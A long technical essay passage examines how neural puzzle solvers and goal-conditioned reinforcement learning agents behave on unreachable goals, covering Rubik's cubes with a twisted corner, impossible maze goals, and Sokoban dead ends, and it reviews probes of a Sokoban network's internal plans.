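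The other feature is a stored ball, a table of every position within R moves of the target. After each step the program checks whether any candidate is in the table, and stops searching if one is. *God's Number is 26 in the Quarter-Turn Metric* (Rokicki and Davidson, 2014) lists how many cubes lie at each distance from the solved one. Adding up those counts gives 105,046 positions for a ball of radius 5 and about 9.2 million for a ball of radius 7. Douglas and Fraser-Taliente found that wide beams need a radius of at least 3 to perform well, and that performance drops sharply without a ball, even on ordinary cubes.

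### The solver on ordinary cubes

The network has 16 million parameters and trained on a single graphics card, using 100 million walks of 30 moves each. Half of the walks began at the solved cube and half began one move away from it, so positions of both parities occur after any number of moves. Every quarter turn flips the parity of a position. If all the walks had begun at the solved cube, none would be at an odd position after an even number of moves, and the score of such a position would be undefined at those times.

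Douglas and Fraser-Taliente also changed how the walks choose their moves. A uniform random walk often undoes its own steps. Their walks move to each neighbor with a probability proportional to 1/p_{t+1}, where p_{t+1} is the chance of a walk being at that neighbor one move later. This steers training toward positions that walks rarely visit. The walks use the network's current estimates of p_{t+1}, so better scores improve exploration, which in turn improves the scores.

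They tested the solver on the 1,000 scrambled cubes from the DeepCubeA work. At a beam width of 2^18, its solutions averaged 21.15 moves, compared with 20.64 for the shortest possible solutions. Takano reports that EfficientCube, with an almost identical network and twenty times as many training scrambles, averaged 21.26 at the same width. Running the search a second time with a shorter clock reduced the solver's average to 21.11, with 76.6% of the solutions as short as possible.

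Their solver solved every ordinary test cube at all widths from 2^7, or 128 candidates, upward. The excess, meaning how many moves longer than necessary the average solution is, falls smoothly as the beam gets wider. Douglas and Fraser-Taliente fit it with

excess = 41.9 / log₂(beam width) − 1.92.

This formula gives us a scale for measuring how much harder the twisted cubes were.

### Choosing what counts as nearby

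Douglas and Fraser-Taliente used the same network for the twisted test, still trained only on the solved cube's orbit. They twisted a single corner of a cube, scrambled it with a random walk, and had the solver try to work back from there. Success is normally easy to define because the cube either ends up solved or doesn't. Here no starting position can reach the solved cube, and they point out that another orbit has no natural solved state, so they had to decide what would count as a good outcome.

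Each of the eight targets is a solved cube with a different corner twisted clockwise. All eight have a total twist of 1 modulo 3 and lie in the same orbit. A player who ended at any of them would probably say the cube was solved apart from one corner.

"Nearby" here means similar in appearance. No sequence of moves connects any of the eight targets to the solved cube. To get from one target to another, a player has to untwist one corner and twist another, which is what the two-corner sequence from the proof of the first law of cubology does. Douglas and Fraser-Taliente believe this takes 14 moves for every pair, based on what several trained models found, but they did not check it with an optimal solver. By Rokicki and Davidson's counts, only about one position in 760,000 is within 14 moves of a given one. The targets are therefore closer together than random positions usually are, but a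 solver that reaches one is still far from the next.

Target counts other than eight are also defensible. Douglas and Fraser-Taliente say that in principle they should perhaps have counted every cube with one, four or seven corners twisted clockwise, which gives 8 + 70 + 8 = 86 targets. If we also allow counterclockwise twists, the count rises to 3^7 = 2,187, which is every cube in this orbit whose only fault is twisted corners. A longer list of targets makes the test easier for the same solver, because the search can end at more cubes. If we treat the distances to the targets as independent, Rokicki and Davidson's counts imply that a perfect solver would need about 17 moves on average to reach the nearest of the 2,187.

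Douglas and Fraser-Taliente also ran the test with a single target, the twisted cube from which the scramble had started. In both versions they stored every state within 5 moves of each target, and a search succeeded when it reached one of these states.

### What the solver did

With eight targets and a beam width of 2^18, the average solution took 20.81 moves, fewer than on ordinary cubes. With one target, the solver failed on 2.7% of the cubes and averaged 25.94 moves on the rest.

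This shows that the network's training also helps it guide searches in the twisted orbit, as the similarity of the orbits had suggested it might. The eight balls together hold about 840,000 of the orbit's 43 quintillion positions. A search of 30 rounds at this width examines at most about 94 million neighbors. If those were random positions, the chance of hitting any of the balls would be about two in a million. The chance would be even smaller with one target, yet the solver reached that target 97.3% of the time.

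The solver's solutions are shorter on average for twisted cubes than for ordinary ones, but this doesn't show that it handles twisted cubes better. Douglas and Fraser-Taliente attribute the shorter solutions to the advantage of having eight targets. They don't say how large that advantage should be, but we can estimate it from the counts by distance.

All eight targets have every piece in its place, so the distances to them from a given starting position are either all even or all odd. In the even case, we can start from the distances to the solved cube. Of all cubes at an even distance from it, about 1.7% are within 18 moves, 65% are at 20, and nearly all the rest are at 22. The twisted orbit is a copy of the solvable one, so the same percentages hold for the distance to any one target. If the eight distances are roughly independent, the chance that at least one is 18 or less is 1 − 0.983^8,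 or about 13%. In nearly all other cases the nearest target is 20 moves away, so the average distance to the nearest target is about 19.7 in the even case.

In the odd case, about 14% of cubes are within 19 moves of a given target, and nearly all the others are 21 moves away. With eight targets, the chance that at least one is within 19 moves is about 70%, and the average distance to the nearest one is about 19.6. A perfect solver should therefore average between 19.6 and 19.7 moves overall, though rounding in the counts for the largest distances could shift this by about 0.1. As a check, the same counts put the average distance to a single target at about 20.7, close to the 20.64 measured on the ordinary test cubes.

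| Starting cubes | Targets | Unsolved at width 2^18 | Average solution found | Perfect solver | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | none | 21.15 | 20.64 (measured) | 0.5 |
| One corner twisted | 8 | none | 20.81 | about 19.65 (estimated) | about 1.2 |
| One corner twisted | 1 | 2.7% | 25.94 | about 20.7 (estimated) | about 5.3 |

With eight targets, a perfect solver's solutions would be about one move shorter, but this solver's were only a third of a move shorter, so its excess more than doubled. By the fitted formula, the solver has an excess of 1.2 on ordinary cubes at a beam width of roughly 2^14, so a twisted corner raises the excess about as much as cutting the beam to a sixteenth of its width. In the one-target test, the excess of 5.3 matches ordinary cubes at a width of about 60, but this comparison is rougher because the average leaves out the cubes the solver failed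 on.

### Why a narrower beam fails

The gap is clearer at smaller beam widths. Douglas and Fraser-Taliente write that performance with eight targets dropped off rapidly and that at 2^14 "we fail to solve all states". This could mean that the solver solved none of the cubes or that it missed some. The second reading is more likely, because they use almost the same words about the one-target test at 2^18, where the solver missed only 2.7%. Either way, a beam of 16,384 candidates was not enough to solve every twisted cube, even with eight targets, while 128 candidates were enough to solve every ordinary cube in the test.

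These numbers give some evidence of how the network treats a twisted cube. As the last section explained, turning any one of the eight corners back produces a valid cube, and these eight valid cubes resemble the twisted one equally. There are three things the network could be doing.

The network does not ignore the twist of the corner that the experimenters turned. If it did, it would choose the same moves as on the corresponding valid cube, and the one-target test would have gone as well as the ordinary test, with an average of about 21.15 moves and no failures. The actual average was nearly five moves longer. This is unsurprising, because on ordinary cubes the network needs the orientation of every corner to choose good moves.

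Suppose instead that the network treated each twisted cube as one of its eight valid lookalikes, picked more or less arbitrarily, and kept that choice throughout the solution. The average with eight targets would again be about 21.15. If it always picked the lookalike nearest to solved, the average would be about 19.65 plus the usual excess of 0.5, or 20.2. The measured 20.81 falls between these. But in either case a width of 2^7 should have been enough, since the solver would in effect be solving ordinary cubes.

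The remaining explanation is that the network's scores on a twisted cube are a blend that points weakly toward several targets. A wide beam can cope with this by holding candidates headed for different targets at the same time. That would also explain how the solver reached one specific target 97.3% of the time when, as Douglas and Fraser-Taliente say, nothing distinguishes that target from the others. A narrow beam has less room for alternatives. Still, sharing the beam is not the whole explanation. A beam of 2^14 split evenly among the eight targets would give each 2,048 candidates, sixteen times as many as an ordinary cube needs, so the scores themselves must be less accurate on twisted cubes than on valid ones.

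All of this is inferred from averages and failure rates. A direct test would compute the network's scores for the twelve moves on a twisted cube and compare them with its scores on each of the eight solvable cubes that differ only in the twist of one corner. Nobody seems to have done this, although it needs only the trained network and a few thousand cubes.

### Does the solver stop?

Each successful search in the experiment ended because of a check against the stored balls, where the experimenters had put the targets. Neither the network nor the search had any other way to recognize a cube with one twisted corner as a good place to end. If the program had been searching only for the solved cube, as it normally does, it could have passed through one of the eight targets and continued until its time ran out.

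The experiment therefore supports the narrower claim that the solver's search passes close to positions a person would call almost solved. It does not show what the solver does next. The proof that greedy play must loop does not settle that either, because this solver's moves also depend on the time remaining.

The balls also hide how the network scores positions close to a target, where a twisted corner should cause the most trouble. Once a candidate is within five moves of a target, the table takes over and the network's scores no longer matter. There are only 105,046 valid positions within five moves of the solved cube, and the training walks passed through them constantly, so the network could have learned them individually. A nearly solved cube with a twisted corner resembles some of these positions but matches none of them. The network's scores there could be much worse than on a thoroughly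 scrambled cube, or they could be sensible, and the result with a ball of radius 5 would look the same either way. Running the twisted test with smaller balls would help, but the results would have to be compared with those on ordinary cubes, because the solver already struggles on ordinary cubes without a ball.

### Does the network give any clue?

Douglas and Fraser-Taliente report no measurement of whether the trained model shows that the graph is disconnected. Their results are solution lengths and success rates, which depend on the beam, the clock and the targets as well as on the network.

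The formula for the backward walk suggests a check that would take little compute. A walk at x must have come from one of x's twelve neighbors, so the twelve backward probabilities must add up to 1. With uniform walks, each probability is a twelfth of the corresponding score, so the twelve scores must add up to 12 on every cube that a walk can reach. Training pushes the network toward this sum on valid cubes but not on twisted ones, so a sum far from 12 would be a warning sign that requires no knowledge of corner twists. (For a network trained with the modified walks, each score has to be weighted by the walk's actual probability of making the move, but the idea is the same.) The check could also fail to detect anything, because if the network computes its scores for a twisted cube in the same way as for a valid one, the sum may be near 12 there too.

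A cruder clue is that the search fails at a beam width where this solver reliably solves ordinary cubes, which is any width of 2^7 or more.

### One defect and one kind of solver

Twisting a corner is one of several ways to make a cube unsolvable. Douglas and Fraser-Taliente did not report tests with a flipped edge or two swapped pieces, and the results may not carry over. With a flipped edge, there would be twelve targets, one for each edge. With a swap, there would be at least 94, because there are 28 pairs of corners and 66 pairs of edges. By their reasoning, more targets should mean shorter solutions, but a swap also changes more stickers than a twist does, which might make the network's scores worse. They also don't say how many twisted cubes they tested. A failure rate of 2.7% would fit 27 failures in 1,000, the size of the ordinary test set.

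Their solver is also unusual in that it takes the time as an input and its scores compare neighboring positions without estimating a distance. A cost-to-go network, such as those that Agostinelli's DeepXube package trains, instead outputs a number of moves for every cube. One could read off its estimates for the eight targets, where the correct answer is infinity, and see whether they are near 0, near the average distance, or somewhere else. The flow network of Morozov and colleagues would also be a good subject because it solved 98.4% of ordinary cubes with a beam of only eight candidates. We could therefore learn more about the network, and less about the search, from its failures on twisted cubes at that width.

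Douglas and Fraser-Taliente suggest training with walks that start from several positions. They expect the backward process to head for the nearer starting positions, or for combinations of features from different ones, and they think this might make questions about connectedness easier to tackle. For the cube, some walks could start from the solved cube and others from a cube with a twisted corner. The scores would then have correct values in both orbits, and the solver would probably bring twisted cubes to the twisted target as reliably as it solves ordinary ones. But whoever sets up the training has to know, or at least suspect, that the other orbit exists in order to supply a starting position in it.

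Another solver could work without a list of targets. *Specifying Goals to Deep Neural Networks with Answer Set Programming* (Agostinelli, Panta and Khandelwal, 2024) trains a network, DeepCubeAg, that takes the goal as an input alongside the cube. The goal can be partial, with colors given for some stickers and the others left blank. If a user left only the three stickers of one corner blank, an ordinary cube would meet the goal by being solved, and a cube from the twisted orbit would meet it by being solved except for that corner. This would define "nearby" for both orbits. However, the network's training cubes were all solvable, and for sliding puzzles the program generates random arrangements and uses parity to check that they are valid, so an impossible start would still be unlike the training examples.

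DeepCubeAg does have a rule for giving up on a goal. In one mode, a logic program proposes goals that fit the user's description, and the solver tries to reach them one at a time. If the search finds no path, the program marks the goal as possibly unreachable, excludes it, and proposes another. The designers wrote this rule, and it treats a goal that is too hard for the search the same as one that no sequence of moves can reach.

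## Experiments with agents sent to goals they cannot reach

Goal-conditioned agents, such as DeepCubeAg, take the goal as an input. Most research on them uses mazes and simulated robots instead of puzzles, and some of it has set impossible goals on purpose. Most of these agents keep learning while they pursue a goal, so repeated failure can change what they do. The network in the twisted-cube test, by contrast, never trained on its failures.

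### Heading for an impossible place

*A Single Goal is All You Need* (Liu, Tang and Eysenbach, August 2024) uses contrastive reinforcement learning, a method that needs no rewards. One network, the critic, learns to score how likely an action a in a state s is to lead to a target g. It turns s and a into a list of numbers φ(s, a) and g into another list ψ(g), then multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results. In training, the program takes a state and action from a past run and a state that came later in the same run, and adjusts both lists so that this pair scores higher than pairings with states drawn at random. A second network, the policy, learns to choose actions with high scores.

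Liu and colleagues gave each agent a single distant goal, such as putting a peg in a hole or reaching the far end of a spiral maze. Random actions never reached any of these goals in at least 40 million steps per task. The agents first succeeded after about 3,200 to 15,900 attempts, depending on the task, and the robot arms learned to push and grasp objects before their first success. The critic's scores therefore guide behavior usefully even when the agent has no evidence that it can reach the goal.

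Liu and colleagues then gave the agent an unreachable goal in a maze. It seemed to head for the goal rather than move at random or stay still, but then got stuck, leaving a fair number of places in the maze unvisited. The evidence is a picture of the agent's paths at different stages of training. Liu and colleagues give no measure of how close it came to the goal, how often it stalled or how much of the maze it covered.

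The mathematics of the critic offers a possible explanation. After training, its score approximates

log [ p(g | s, a) / p(g) ],

where the numerator is how often runs that pass through s and a later visit g, and the denominator is how often runs visit g at all. No run visits an impossible goal, so the ratio is 0/0, just as it is for a twisted cube in the solver of Douglas and Fraser-Taliente. The score then depends on how the network generalizes. If it reads positions as coordinates, it probably treats an impossible position much like the reachable ones next to it. The agent would then go to the best-scoring place it can reach and stay there. Liu and colleagues did not test this.

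### What happens when the search goes on

In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) investigate why these agents explore at all. Assuming that training makes φ(s, a) match the average representation of the states that follow, they prove that the policy in effect maximizes a hidden reward, the similarity ψ(s)·ψ(g) between each state the agent visits and the goal. To test this, they replaced the representations of a patch of floor in a four-room maze with the goal's representation. The agent visited the patch far more often, and frequently made a detour to it even on runs that reached the real goal.

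A second theorem covers the period before the agent finds the goal. Training pushes the representations of visited states apart, and any component they all share with the goal doesn't help with that. Because every representation has the same fixed length, a larger shared component leaves less length for the components that differ. Training therefore shrinks the shared component until the visited states' similarity to the goal is zero. The agent is then no longer drawn to places it has already searched, and it moves on to new ones.

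Bastankhah and colleagues also examined a goal that doesn't exist. They used a small version of the algorithm that stores 16 numbers for each position in the maze instead of using a neural network. The goal was a random list of numbers that belonged to no position, and nearly all positions started out similar to it. The agent eventually covered the whole maze, and the similarity fell to zero everywhere. The policy chooses actions in proportion to exp(similarity/τ), where τ is a constant, so equal similarities made all actions equally likely and the agent wandered at random indefinitely. An agent that received a new random goal at the start of every run did worse, because the similarities fell unevenly and it often became trapped in small regions where they were slightly higher.

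This behavior is quite different from getting stuck on the way to the goal. One likely reason is that the theorem assumes the goal's representation stays fixed while the visited states' representations change. This holds when each position has its own entry in a table. In a neural network, an adjustment for a position next to an impossible goal also changes the goal's representation, so the two may stay similar however often the agent visits that position. The theorem's explanation also relies on representations having a fixed length, and Liu and colleagues did not fix the length of theirs.

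In the small version, zero similarity everywhere is an internal sign that the goal is out of reach. But it appears only after the agent has covered the maze, so detecting it takes about as much work as an exhaustive search, which is infeasible on a cube. Bastankhah and colleagues expect a neural network to extend the drop in similarity to nearby places the agent hasn't visited. That would save time, but zero similarity would no longer prove that the agent had looked everywhere.

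### Why hindsight relabeling never shows an impossible goal

Many goal-conditioned agents train with hindsight relabeling. DeepXube's option for giving a failed search a new goal is a specific case of this method. In *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025) give the example of a robot that sets out from A to B but ends up at C. The program stores the run as a successful trip to C, and usually to the places along the way as well. Without relabeling, nearly all early runs would count as failures, and the agent would have little to learn from.

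The new goal is always a state the agent reached later in the same run, so a state is never paired with a goal that cannot be reached from it, no matter how long training lasts. The positive examples in contrastive reinforcement learning have the same limitation, because the state and goal in each example come from one run. Each failed attempt at an impossible goal therefore produces successful examples for other goals.

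Zhang and colleagues point out that relabeling discards what the run shows about B, so their method evaluates each run a second time to recover that information. The network estimates the probability that an action leads to a goal. For C, the training target is 1. For B, the target is the similarity between B and the place where the run ended. A second network learns this similarity from how close together in time states occur in the agent's own runs. If the similarity is low, the actions count as poor choices for reaching B. Zhang and colleagues report that the method matches or beats leading relabeling methods on a range of tasks.

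If the goal is impossible, every run would end somewhere else, so the estimated probability of success should fall for every action the agent tries. But the same would happen early in training with a goal that is only difficult. The second network would also have to estimate how similar the impossible goal is to other states without data from any run that reached it.

### Training on targets that are out of reach

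Some agents plan by generating their own intermediate targets, and the generator can produce impossible ones. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, using a grid world they built called SwordShieldMonster. The agent must avoid lava and collect a sword and a shield before it fights a monster. It can't drop either item, so once it has the sword, it can never return to a state without it.

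For a planning agent called Skipper, about 3% of the generated targets were states that don't exist in the game, such as a position surrounded by lava. About another 5% were real states that the agent could no longer reach, as the solved state is for a solver that starts from a cube with a twisted corner. Agents can misjudge both kinds of target. In one example, an agent that already had both items planned a route through a state in which it had neither.

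Zhao and colleagues added a network, the evaluator, that estimates the number of steps D from a state s to a target g. Its update is

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g),

where s′ is the next state. D is zero once the agent reaches the target and infinite if the game ends first. This closely resembles DeepCubeA's update, and for an impossible target the estimates rise forever in the same way. To keep them finite, the evaluator outputs a histogram with 16 bins, and the last bin collects everything that takes 16 steps or more. Impossible targets end up there, but so do possible ones that are far away. This matters little to a planner that only needs nearby targets. For a cube solver, the histogram would need more than 26 bins before the last one could mean "unsolvable".

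The evaluator must also train on impossible targets. Half of its training pairs take the state and target from the same run, a quarter take them from different runs, and a quarter use targets from the generator. If the agent picked up the sword first in one run and the shield first in another, a state from the first run and a target from the second can form an impossible pair. These pairs don't need labels, because the update raises the evaluator's estimate for them.

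Zhao and colleagues trained Skipper on 50 game layouts for 1.5 million steps, repeated this with 20 random seeds, and tested it on new layouts. With the evaluator, Skipper's estimates for both sorts of impossible target were much more accurate. It also made significantly fewer plans that relied on those targets and performed better on the new layouts. A second planning agent, LEAP, also made fewer such plans and performed better with the evaluator. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how to attach the evaluator to other agents, including Dreamer, which trains on imagined sequences of events. States that the evaluator rejects would no longer count toward Dreamer's training targets.

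Mixing states from different runs produces impossible pairs in this game because picking up an item is irreversible. It would not do so for a cube solver trained on scrambles of the solved cube, because these are all in one orbit, meaning that each can be reached from any other. The training data would have to include cubes from another orbit.

In other settings, random pairs produce too many impossible goals. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (Yang and Pajarinen, 2025) trains agents on a fixed collection of recorded robot runs. Giving each state a goal from elsewhere in the collection helps the agent combine parts of different runs, but many of these goals are unreachable and make the policy worse. The method therefore trains a classifier on pairs from hindsight relabeling, whose goals are all reachable, and on random pairs, whose goals may or may not be. The classifier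 turns the agent's value estimate into a reachability score between 0 and 1, and the method samples pairs with higher scores more often.

Yang and Pajarinen's method improved the average score of TD3BC, a standard algorithm, on all six simulated robot tasks when half the data came from expert runs. The score for rotating a block in a robot hand rose from 32.81 to 49.43. Gains were smaller or absent for some other algorithms. Yang and Pajarinen did not design the classifier to identify impossible goals reliably. They would rather keep an impossible goal than lose a possible one, and they weight each goal by e raised to its reachability score. A goal with a score of 0 therefore still gets 1/e, about 37%, of the weight of a goal with a score of 1.

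### Choosing goals by novelty and reachability

An agent that explores by setting its own goals also needs to avoid impossible ones. A common rule is to choose the state it has visited least. If the agent can't reach that state, its visit count stays low and the rule keeps choosing it. Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, published in September 2026, propose the score

SUN(g | s) = V(s, g) / n_g,

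where n_g is the number of times the agent has visited g and V(s, g) is the expected value of γ^τ. Here τ is the number of steps the agent needs to reach g from s, and γ is the discount factor. If the agent never arrives, the value is 0.

They prove that a goal g scores exactly 0 if no available policy has any chance of reaching it from s, however rarely the agent has visited g. This is because a goal that the agent never reaches contributes nothing to V. The agent's current state always has V = 1 and thus a positive score, so an impossible goal can never have the highest score. A score of 1/n_g alone ranks a rarely visited impossible goal above nearly everything else.

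The theorem requires exact values, and small errors can make the agent choose an impossible goal. With γ = 0.99, a goal ten steps away that the agent has visited 50 times scores 0.904/50, or about 0.018. An impossible goal that the agent has visited once (in an earlier run that started elsewhere, for example) should score 0. If the network wrongly estimates that goal's value as 0.05, the goal scores 0.05 and the agent chooses it.

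Yang and colleagues measured how often agents choose goals they cannot reach in two grid worlds where the reachable places were known. One has three separate rooms, and the agent starts in the third only 5% of the time. In the other, the agent can enter one of the four rooms but never leave it. Agents that used the SUN score chose impossible goals about one-eighth as often as agents that used novelty alone, and mostly early in training. AdaGoal, an earlier method that prefers goals on which several value networks disagree, kept choosing them throughout training. Yang and colleagues suggest that the networks stop disagreeing about an impossible goal only after enough failures to correct every network.

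The design of the network also mattered. When the agent's position and the goal passed through the same layers, the network gave similar-looking places similar representations, so it assigned values above zero to some unreachable goals that looked close. Separate layers for position and goal made accurate values much easier to learn. Networks that estimate distances for the cube could easily make the same mistake on a cube with a twisted corner.

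A SUN agent also gives up on a goal and picks a new one if its estimate of V falls below what it was when the agent chose the goal. With exact values and no randomness, V grows by a factor of 1/γ with every step toward the goal. Agents that kept one goal for the whole run did badly in the world with the one-way room, because after entering it by accident they went on pursuing goals outside it. But the estimate can also fall when the goal is possible and the network had overestimated its value. For a solver with only one goal, a drop would be a reason to doubt its estimates but would not prove that the puzzle is unsolvable.

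A low value is also ambiguous. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues analyze a simplified method that starts every goal with an estimated value of zero, so a goal the agent has never tried looks the same as an impossible one. They therefore filter goals, accepting one only if moves the agent has actually made connect the starting state to it. This filter never accepts an impossible goal, but it also rejects every possible goal to which the agent has not yet found a path. On a cube, it would reject the solved state until the solver had solved the cube.

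## Sokoban: puzzles that the solver's own moves make unsolvable

A cube with a twisted corner is unsolvable from the start, but in Sokoban a solver can make a solvable puzzle unsolvable with a legal move. The player walks around a grid of walls and floor and has to push every box onto a target square. The player can push only one box at a time and can never pull, so some pushes cannot be undone.

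A box in the top left corner of the board, with walls above it and to its left, can never be moved. The walls stop it from moving up or left, and the player would have to stand where a wall is to push it right or down. If the corner is not a target, the puzzle can no longer be solved.

Other dead ends are harder to spot. Two boxes side by side against a wall block each other, although either could slide along the wall if the other weren't there. One box can cut off the only route to another box's target, so whether the level can still be solved depends on the order of the pushes.

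Every face turn on the cube can be undone, so a solvable cube stays solvable. In Sokoban, a push can make a solvable position unsolvable, and no later move can make it solvable again. No invariant can separate the solvable positions from the unsolvable ones, because an invariant stays the same under every legal move, while a single push can change whether the puzzle is solvable. Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, like Rush Hour, so we can't expect a fast test that recognizes every dead end on boards of any size.

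The boards that researchers use are small, though. Levels in Boxoban, a widely used collection, have an eight-by-eight playing area with four boxes and four targets. There are at most 635,376 ways to place the boxes, each leaving 60 squares for the player, so a level has at most about 38 million positions. A computer can label every one as solvable or not, which gives experimenters the correct answer for each position even though no short formula does.

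### Whether training ever includes a dead end

DeepCubeA, which learns to solve the Rubik's cube from scrambles of the solved state, also has a Sokoban version. Many positions can't be reached from a finished level by ordinary pushes, so Agostinelli and colleagues made the training positions by pulling the boxes instead. A pull is a push in reverse, so every training position can be solved by pushing the boxes back, and none is a dead end.

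The network still has to rate dead ends during training, because DeepCubeA sets each training target to one plus the lowest estimate among the neighboring positions. Every neighbor of a solvable cube is also solvable, but a solvable Sokoban position can have a dead end next to it. Suppose a level is 20 moves from solved, its best neighbor has the correct estimate of 19, and another move pushes a box into a corner. If the network rates the corner position at 5, the training target for the solvable position becomes 6 instead of 20. The corner position is never a training position, so no term in the loss corrects the 5.

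DeepCubeA still solved all 1,000 test levels, examining about 1,050 positions per level on average. But its search makes no actual move until it has found a complete solution. If it follows a dead end, it loses some time and then tries another path from its queue. The perfect score therefore shows that the estimates were good enough to guide a search on solvable levels, but it is little evidence of how the network rates dead ends.

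Networks that learn by trial and error instead play whole levels, and early in training they often push a box into a corner, where it gets stuck. In 2019, Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a recurrent network on Sokoban this way, and most of the later research uses their design. The network's memory is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers, and the network updates it three times before every move. In *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave rebuilt the network, trained it for two billion moves, and released the trained version, which has 1.29 million parameters.

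Their reward scheme has no explicit penalty for dead ends but still punishes them heavily. The player loses 0.1 points per move, gains 1 for putting a box on a target, loses 1 for taking it off, and gains 10 for finishing the level. A level ends when the player solves it or reaches a limit of 91 to 120 moves. A player who solves a four-box level in 30 moves scores 4 + 10 − 3 = 11 points. One who gets the last box stuck off its target and plays on until move 120 scores 3 − 12 = −9.

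The network also has an output called the critic, which estimates future reward and should be low for dead ends. Training discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.97 per move. With 100 moves left and no further box that can reach a target, the correct estimate is about −3.2. If the level is 30 moves from solved and the network will solve it, the correct estimate is at least 2.5. But if one box is left and the network will take 100 moves to solve the level, the correct estimate is about −2.6, close to that of a dead end.

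A second reason a low value would not prove a level unsolvable is that the critic estimates how much reward this particular network will collect, and the network fails on many levels that have solutions. It solved 99.3% of the ordinary test levels but only 42.8% of the hard ones. An accurate critic would assign many of those hard levels a value as low as that of a locked level.

### Walking in circles

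Guez and colleagues found that their network solved more levels if it received the starting position several times before it had to move. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues confirmed this on 50,000 levels of medium difficulty. The network solved 76.6% of them with no extra computing steps and 81.3% with six.

Part of the gain seems to come from avoiding dead ends. In one level, the network without extra steps began by pushing box C one square to the right. When it came back to deliver box A, box B could no longer reach its target. The network then delivered C and D and mostly stayed still. With extra steps, it delivered A first and solved the level. On average, in levels the network solved only with extra steps, it delivered the first three boxes later than it had without them and the fourth one earlier, as one would expect if it had previously been delivering the easy boxes first. Garriga-Alonso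 and colleagues don't report how many of the remaining failures were dead ends and how many were solvable positions in which the network ran out of time.

A later version of the paper mentions in passing that once a level is locked, the network moves in cycles until the time limit. Like the cube solvers, the network has no move that means "give up". The remark about cycles is the closest thing to a direct observation of these networks on unsolvable positions, but the paper gives no measurements of this behavior.

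The network often walks in circles on solvable levels too, so a cycle is not a reliable sign that a level is locked. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues counted 13,702 cycles on the medium levels. Most began within the first five moves, before the network had done much that could lock a level. Giving the network six extra computing steps at the start removed about three quarters of these early cycles. The researchers also replaced each cycle with an equal number of computing steps in which the player stood still. In at least 60% of cases, the network then went through exactly the same positions as it had after the cycle, for at least the next 30 moves. They conclude that the network often walks in circles to gain computing time, even though each move lowers its reward by 0.1.

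The earlier proof that greedy play must loop forever doesn't apply to this network, because the network has a memory. When the player and all the boxes are back where they were, the memory may have changed, so the next move can be different. The network can therefore make progress internally while the board repeats. Some cycles do go on forever, even on a level with a solution. In one training level, the network kept putting one box on a target, removing it, and putting a second box on the same target.

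Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also tested whether the network's memory records that it is in a cycle. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts one fact from a network's internal numbers, and measured it with the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and is 100% for a perfect classifier. The probe scored 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for answering "yes" every time. They take this to mean that the network does not represent whether it is in a cycle. If they are right, the network's memory has no ready-made signal that it is stuck.

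### Reading the plan from the network's memory

Probes work much better for the moves that the network is about to make. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network of the same design for 250 million moves and then recorded it playing 3,000 levels. They labelled every square at every moment with the direction in which the player would next push a box off it, or "never" if no such push came. Their probe tried to predict this label from the 32 numbers that one layer of the network's memory holds for that square. It did far better than a probe that saw the board instead of the memory, so the network must have worked out much of the answer itself.

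The predictions, drawn on the board as arrows, form connected paths from boxes to targets. In one example, the network first planned a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one before moving the box. Bush and colleagues also made the network carry out a different plan by changing its memory by hand.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) showed in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that one can read the plan without a probe. The memory consists of 96 sheets, each with one number per square, and 59 of them directly hold planned paths. On a sheet for "box moves right", for example, a high number on a square means that a box on that square will go right. When they erased what these 59 sheets carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 sheets reduced it by only 10.5%.

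They also worked out how the network forms a plan. Short path segments appear next to the boxes and the targets. The network's weights then extend the segments square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, until they meet. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers on the sheets. When a path runs into an obstacle, these negative numbers spread back along the path and erase it, which leaves room for another route. If two routes remain for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

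This mechanism suggests how a dead end might appear in a network's internal state. A box in a corner can't move, so the network should erase any path that starts there, and no path from the box's target should ever connect with it. An observer who saw a box without a path to any target could suspect that the level was unsolvable. Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of this prediction, or of any of these networks on levels that were unsolvable from the start.

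There is already evidence that a missing path would not prove that a level is unsolvable. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues built levels that require pushing boxes through a series of zigzag lanes. The network solved levels up to 15 by 15. On larger ones it pushed boxes through some of the lanes but did not find the complete route, although one existed. The probes have a similar limitation because their labels record what the network went on to do. "Never" is the correct label for a box in a corner, but also for a box already on its target and for one that the network does not get to before time runs out.

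A fair test would compare the critic's values and the planned paths within pairs of positions that differ by a single push, one solvable and the other a dead end, as determined by exhaustive search. Separating simple dead ends, such as a box in a corner, from those that involve several boxes would also help, because the network updates each square mostly from the squares around it and may handle the simple ones much better.

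### Training a detector on purpose

One can also train a program directly to classify positions as solvable or unsolvable. Ståhlberg, Francès and Seipp did this for planning problems in *Learning Generalized Unsolvability Heuristics for Classical Planning* (2021). They took small problems of each type, explored every reachable state, and labeled the states with no path to the goal. Their program then learned a logical formula, built from the terms that define the problem, that separates the two groups. People can read the formula, and it applies to larger problems of the same type. Classification accuracy was often high, and for some types of problem they showed that the formula picks out exactly the unsolvable states.

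Such a detector is trained on correctly labeled dead ends, which DeepCubeA's Sokoban network lacks. But the labels come from exhaustive search, so the method needs versions of the problem small enough to search, and what holds for them must also hold for larger ones. In Sokoban, a box in a non-target corner is a dead end on boards of any size. But a board with four boxes can't contain dead ends that involve five or six.

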